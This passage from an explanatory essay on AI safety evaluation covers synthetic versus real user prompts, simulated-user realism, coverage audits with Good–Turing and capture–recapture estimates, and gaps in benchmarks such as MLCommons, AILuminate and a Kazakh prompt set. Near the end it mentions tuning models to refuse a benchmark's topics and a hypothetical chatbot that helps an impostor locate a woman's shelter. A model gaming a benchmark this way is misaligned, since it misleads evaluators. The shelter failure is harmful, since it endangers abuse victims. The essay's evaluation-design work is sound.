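| Chatbot A | 6% | 30% |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 12% |
| Chatbot C | 20% | 22% |

Chatbot A looks safest on the synthetic prompts but is the worst on the real ones. A and B differ by 18 points on the real prompts, with a margin of error of about 11, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The evaluator could still choose the right chatbot if every one did 15 points worse on real prompts, but here the gap between synthetic and real scores varies by chatbot, so no fixed correction would help.

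Companies can also check whether simulated users respond to a change in a product as real users do. *UserArena* (2026) compared how a new way of ranking products affected simulated shoppers with how it affected real shoppers in an experiment. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real effect, and several others reproduced less than a third. A company could similarly test whether a change that makes a chatbot safer for simulated users also makes it safer in a sample of real conversations.

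Using several simulators cannot replace the sample of real users. *Wrong Together* (2026) distinguishes agreement among simulated respondents from the validity of their answers, and argues that any correction of simulated estimates must itself be checked against human evidence. If five models all write polite, complete questions, we learn that the models share a habit but not whether real users write that way.

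### Whether better models will close the gap

Optimists can reply that simulated users will soon be realistic because models improve quickly, and some evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable GPT models tended to simulate customers more realistically. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study that found similar slopes for participants and their simulated twins, which suggests that simulations can sometimes capture how people respond to a change.

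More capable models have not reliably simulated users more realistically. Zhou and colleagues found no dependable link between capability and realism outside the GPT series, and the larger models that Chen and colleagues tested stereotyped people at least as strongly as the smallest one. In UserArena, published in October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna overestimated how strongly real shoppers would respond. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be clear, polite and helpful, which prepares them poorly to play someone who is confused, curt or afraid.

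Training a model specifically to imitate users seems more promising. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compared models that write descriptions of users for a simulator. Replacing a small model with GPT-5.5 raised the fidelity score from 3.41 to 3.90, while training the small model for the task raised it to 4.95. AutoSim also closed a gap in behaviour by changing the model's weights after better instructions had failed.

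Assistants can look worse when simulated users are more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which assistants appeared to perform substantially worse when models trained on real users' messages played the users. But training a model to imitate users doesn't guarantee realism. UserLM-8B, a small model trained this way, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, well below the best general-purpose models.

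The gap between simulated and real users will probably narrow for people whose conversations developers can collect. But if a woman whose partner is tracking her deletes every conversation, developers can't train a model on her messages and evaluators can't check a simulation of her against them. The nearest real sample may come from women who have left their abusers and remember what they typed, or were too frightened to type. A simulated user that matches the messages they remember could still be wrong about how a woman writes while her partner is in the next room.

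## Checking which people and situations an evaluation set leaves out

An evaluator could combine forum posts, donated conversations, workshop prompts and simulated users, and still have no prompt from anyone in the position of the woman with the tracker. A coverage audit can reveal some gaps that reading through the set won't. The auditor compares the prompts with an independent list of people and situations, and records what is on the list but not in the set.

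### The steps of an audit

Suppose that an evaluation set consists of 200 random questions about technology-facilitated abuse from one forum. An auditor could check it in six steps:

1. Find an independent list. Helpline statistics, surveys of survivors and shelters' case files all describe situations without relying on the forum. The list should also include who needs help, what they need, which languages they use and how they ask, for example in a full question or three frightened words.
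2. Label each prompt. Two people do this separately and compare results. They write "not stated" where a prompt leaves something out, instead of guessing.
3. Count the prompts in each cell, which is a combination such as "tracker in a car, abuser lives in the house".
4. Mark the empty cells, and also those with a single prompt, since one answer says little about how often a model fails.
5. Rank the gaps by likely harm. If ten callers couldn't get into a shared streaming account and two had an abuser who found their new address through a child's tablet, the tablet should come first.
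6. Fill the gaps or declare them. Some are too dangerous to fill with real people's questions.

Suppose a helpline's list has 50 types of situation, and the forum questions include 30 of them. Coverage is 60%. If those 30 types account for 90% of the helpline's calls, coverage weighted by calls is 90%. The auditor should report both figures because the rare types may be the most dangerous.

If the auditor had instead compiled the list from the 200 questions, coverage would be 100%, because every type on the list would appear in the set. Compiling it from more posts on the same forum would be only slightly better, because coverage could stay near 100% even if no closely monitored woman had ever posted there. A list written by a language model is also only partly independent, because models learn from public text, including forums.

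Helpline records leave out people who can't make a private call, so it helps to also check the evaluation set against a source with different gaps, such as a survey. Using statistics puts few people at risk, but a rare combination of details in a case file can identify a caller, so the helpline's own staff should read the files and give the auditor only general types of case.

### Estimating how much of a source is still unseen

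Statisticians can also estimate what a sample has missed from how often each type appears in it. Suppose that the 200 forum questions contain 60 types of situation, of which 24 appear once and 12 appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next question will be of a new type:

types seen once ÷ number of questions = 24 ÷ 200 = 12%

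If you take one question out of the set, the other 199 may not include any of its type. This happens with 24 of the 200 questions.

The remaining 88% is the estimated share of future questions whose type is already in the set, which can differ from the share of all types that the set covers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a conversion that treats the two shares as equal, which here would give 60 ÷ 0.88, or about 68 types. That would be right if all types were equally common. But unseen types tend to be rarer than seen ones, so the other 12% of questions likely includes more than the eight unseen types this estimate implies.

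Chao's estimator, from 1984, allows for this by comparing the types seen once with those seen twice:

types seen + (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 60 + 24² ÷ 24 = 84

When a sample has many types seen once and few seen twice, the source probably contains many rare types, some of which the sample missed by chance. The result is a lower bound, so the forum probably has at least about 84 types, and the set lacks at least 24 of them.

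A type with one prompt is hardly tested either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing reasoning to types that have some examples but fewer than a chosen minimum. In the invented set, the estimated chance that the next question belongs to a type seen exactly once is 2 × 12 ÷ 200, which is also 12%. About a quarter of future questions would therefore belong to types with one prompt or none in the set.

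These estimates are rough. The 12% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the true figure could easily be 5% or 19%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) reports that Good–Turing estimates can have extremely high variance, and uses a smoothed version instead. An evaluator who recalculates after every batch and stops when the figure looks low may stop too early because one batch happened to lower the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) avoids this problem with an upper limit that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. That limit applies to the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, which matters more than the chance of meeting a new kind of question.

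The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the auditor defines the types. If the auditor merged the 60 types into ten broad topics with several questions each, no topic would appear only once, and the estimate would fall to zero even though no prompts had been added.

Both formulas assume a random sample and describe only the source it came from. An evaluator could collect 20,000 more posts, bring the Good–Turing estimate close to zero and still have nothing from women who never post because their partners read their phones.

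### Comparing two sources

A second source can give some idea of what the forum lacks. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. This method is called capture–recapture, and an auditor can apply it to types of situation. In the invented case, the forum questions contain 60 types, the helpline's list has 50, and 30 types appear in both. The forum questions therefore include 60% of the helpline's types. If they include the same share of all types, the total is

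60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two sources together contain 80 types, so about 20 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that a situation's presence in one source doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other, which is often false. People who recognise a problem are more likely both to post about it and to phone a helpline, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. With an overlap of 40 types instead of 30, the estimate would be only 75. But if people who get a good answer on the forum don't need to call, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

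Situations that neither source can capture don't affect the calculation. If there were another 40 types of situation that victims could never safely mention to anyone, the estimate would still be 100. A third source, such as hospital records, might reveal some of them.

Evaluators can compare types of situation without names, but using capture–recapture to count survivors would mean linking the same woman's records across two sets, which could put her in danger.

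### What reviewers found in safety benchmarks

The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues is the broadest audit so far. It sorted them by how well people already understood the risks they test:

- 170 tested known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests.
- 33 searched for new forms of risks that people already anticipated.
- Five tested problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues. Harms that fall differently on vulnerable groups are one example of such a problem.
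- Two used methods that could reveal entirely unforeseen risks.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review list the risks they leave out. For the other 138, readers can't tell whether the developers chose to leave out a risk or never thought of it. The review classified risks, not users, so it doesn't show how many benchmarks include people who are abused, ill or very young.

Yu and colleagues also describe a smaller audit that used an outside list. AIR 2024, a safety benchmark, takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Its developers compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the most comprehensive of the three covered 71% of the detailed categories. The list was useful because the earlier developers hadn't written their prompts from it. The AIR 2024 developers did, so the list can't reveal gaps in their own benchmark. Regulations are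 also a poor guide to what frightened people ask.

### MLCommons and the "vulnerable user"

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, tried to include vulnerable users explicitly in an early safety benchmark. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, divided 43,090 prompts among three "personas", or kinds of user:

| Hazard | Typical user | Malicious user | Vulnerable user |
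|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 720 | None | 1,090 |
| Hate | 720 | 26,530 | None |
| Violent crimes | 720 | 4,390 | None |
| Four other hazards | 2,880 | 6,040 | None |

The vulnerable user was an adult willing to harm themselves, and accounted for 1,090 prompts, or 2.5% of the total. The developers made these prompts by putting each of 55 sentence fragments into several templates. Because every fragment appears repeatedly, a Good–Turing estimate of how much the set leaves out, based on fragments, would be zero, although 55 fragments can't cover every way a person in despair might ask for help.

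A survivor of domestic violence doesn't fit any of the benchmark's three personas. The typical user has no experience of the hazards, the malicious user wants to hurt somebody, and the vulnerable user is at risk only of suicide or self-harm. The benchmark included domestic violence, but as a crime that a chatbot might encourage.

Vidgen and colleagues called this version preliminary, warned against using it to assess safety, and proposed adding people such as victims' relatives. Their table also marked the combinations they hadn't tested, so the gap was easy to find.

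The next version, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), uses 24,000 English prompts across 12 hazards, again with personas. One persona is naive and the other knows something about AI safety measures, but each is defined as "malicious or vulnerable users". Vulnerable people can now appear under any hazard, but nobody can separate the model's results for them from its results for attackers.

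The scoring also passes any advice about health, law or money that includes a disclaimer, even if the advice is inaccurate. A chatbot could give the father with credit-card debt ruinous advice and still pass, as long as it told him to consult a professional.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts and guidelines follow American norms, and that privacy makes it almost impossible to use recorded prompts from real users. MLCommons' guide to version 1.1, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, also says the prompts are artificial. Version 1.1 adds French. Suppliers had already produced Chinese and Hindi prompts during work on version 1.0, but MLCommons still describes support for those languages as in development. It has also drafted a test of attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which extends coverage of attackers but not of people at risk.

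The consortium's list of problems with version 0.5 of its benchmark gave others a starting point for *BenchRisk*, a register of ways in which benchmarks mislead people. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the register's compilers later added problems from version 1.0, whether or not anyone had found a remedy. Evaluators could keep a similar register of the people and situations that their evaluation sets leave out.

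### Kazakh prompts and the question of translation

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Counting languages alone exaggerates the gap, because some have far more speakers than others. The 12 South Asian languages in *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, have over 1.2 billion native speakers. But the count still shows that many people have no test in their own language.

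Almost no safety prompts in Kazakh were publicly available until Zaghouani, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) published 5,717 in *KZ-SafetyPrompts*. A small team of native speakers wrote short messages in the style of children and teenagers, averaging six words, and then translated them into English. Nine of the set's eleven categories at least partly match those in three widely used English-language lists of risks, but the other two, school pressure and family, have no equivalent there. One family prompt is a question about whether constant shouting at home is normal. But only 14% of the family prompts contain a question mark, and many just describe a situation. HelpBench left out posts without a clear question, so it would probably have excluded many messages like these.

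A translated set has the same gaps as the original. If an English set has no prompts about family conflict, its Kazakh translation won't have any either. Translation is still useful for comparison, because asking a model the same question in two languages can show whether it treats speakers of one language worse. For *IndicSafe*, native speakers translated the intent of English prompts rather than the exact words, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 prompts in each language.

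For Hindi, MLCommons let its main suppliers combine machine translation with human revision, and also asked Tattle, an Indian organisation, to write new prompts. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes how Tattle brought together 23 people who use Hindi every day, including social workers, journalists and psychologists. They produced 2,000 prompts about hate and sex-related crimes through six 90-minute online workshops.

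The Kazakh results don't yet show what an English test would miss. GPT-4o refused 28% of a sample of 1,001 prompts, from 5.5% of those about family to 54% of those about illegal goods and activities. Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that the prompts expose gaps that English-only evaluation doesn't capture, but they didn't test the model on the English translations, so the differences could come from the subjects rather than the language. Refusal is also a poor measure here, as they partly acknowledge. A child who describes shouting at home needs help, and the program that detected refusals counted referrals to support services as refusals.

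A model may answer the Kazakh writers' prompts badly because of the language or because of the situations they describe. An evaluator could find out which by giving the model each prompt in both Kazakh and English and scoring the answers with the same rubric. If the answers are bad only in Kazakh, the model handles the language poorly. If they are bad in both, the Kazakh writers have found a situation that developers overlooked in English too.

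The set also needs an independent audit. The writers worked from a checklist of planned subtopics, sometimes with suggestions from language models. Checking the prompts against that checklist would show whether the writers followed their plan, but not whether the plan reflects the lives of Kazakh teenagers. Comparing the prompts with records from a children's helpline in Kazakhstan would be a better test.

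### Too many cells and too few labels

The number of cells soon outgrows any budget. *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark about risks to older people, lists 50 detailed types of risk. If an auditor combined them with 12 languages, whether the person lives alone and whether someone else reads their messages, there would be

50 × 12 × 2 × 2 = 2,400 cells

Ten prompts per cell would mean 24,000 prompts, which is still far fewer per group than a precise failure rate requires.

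Software testers often cover every pair of values instead of every combination. Here, 600 prompts would be enough to cover every pair, including each risk in each language. But some dangers depend on three circumstances at once. An older woman might ask in Nepali about money missing from her account, while the son who took it lives with her and reads her messages. Social workers or advocates could name such combinations, and the evaluator could add them by hand.

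Not every empty cell is a fault. For example, the teenagers' conversations in YAIR contained 66 of the 91 listed risks, partly because a few of the others can't appear in a conversation.

Labels can also hide differences between people. "Older user" covers a retired engineer and a man with dementia who answers every phone call. Allowing only one label per prompt makes this worse. In the Kazakh set, a message about self-harm after a family conflict is labeled only as self-harm, so the family category loses some of its most dangerous cases. Evaluators should allow several labels per prompt and base them on circumstances that change the right answer. Lists used to choose prompts, such as the 17 types and 28 means of abuse that Prakash and colleagues used, need the same care.

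Publishing a list of gaps could help people who want to exploit them. A company might improve its model only for the people and situations it knows a benchmark covers. The rules for version 0.5 of MLCommons' benchmark barred one form of this, tuning models to refuse the topics in the test. A scammer might also use the list to find groups that nobody has tested, though they can already try a chatbot directly.

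Publishing a specific failure is more dangerous than publishing a gap in testing. For example, if a report reveals that a chatbot will help find a woman's shelter for a user who claims to be her worried brother, an abuser could use that tactic. Evaluators should report such a failure privately to the developer and withhold the details until it is fixed. They can still say publicly that they haven't tested for people who pose as relatives. If they hide that gap, a shelter might recommend the chatbot, assuming somebody has checked.

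### A disclosure form

The authors of a dataset could publish a form like this one, completed here for the invented forum set:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whom are the results meant to describe? | English-speaking adults who face technology-facilitated abuse |
| Where did the prompts come from? | 200 random questions from one public forum |
| Who could not appear in that source? | People who can't post safely, or don't recognise the abuse |
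| Who compiled the audit list? | A helpline, from its calls; its staff did not choose the prompts |
| How much of the list does the set cover? | 30 of 50 situations, which account for 90% of calls |
| How much of the source is unseen? | About 12% of new forum questions, with a margin of error of seven points |
| Which languages and ways of asking are missing? | All languages except English; messages of only a few words |
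| Which gap could do the most harm? | Users whose abuser reads the conversation |
| Why does that gap remain? | Recruiting these users could expose them |
| What should nobody conclude from a good score? | That the chatbot is safe for closely monitored people |
| Who will update the form, and when? | The dataset's authors and the helpline, every year |
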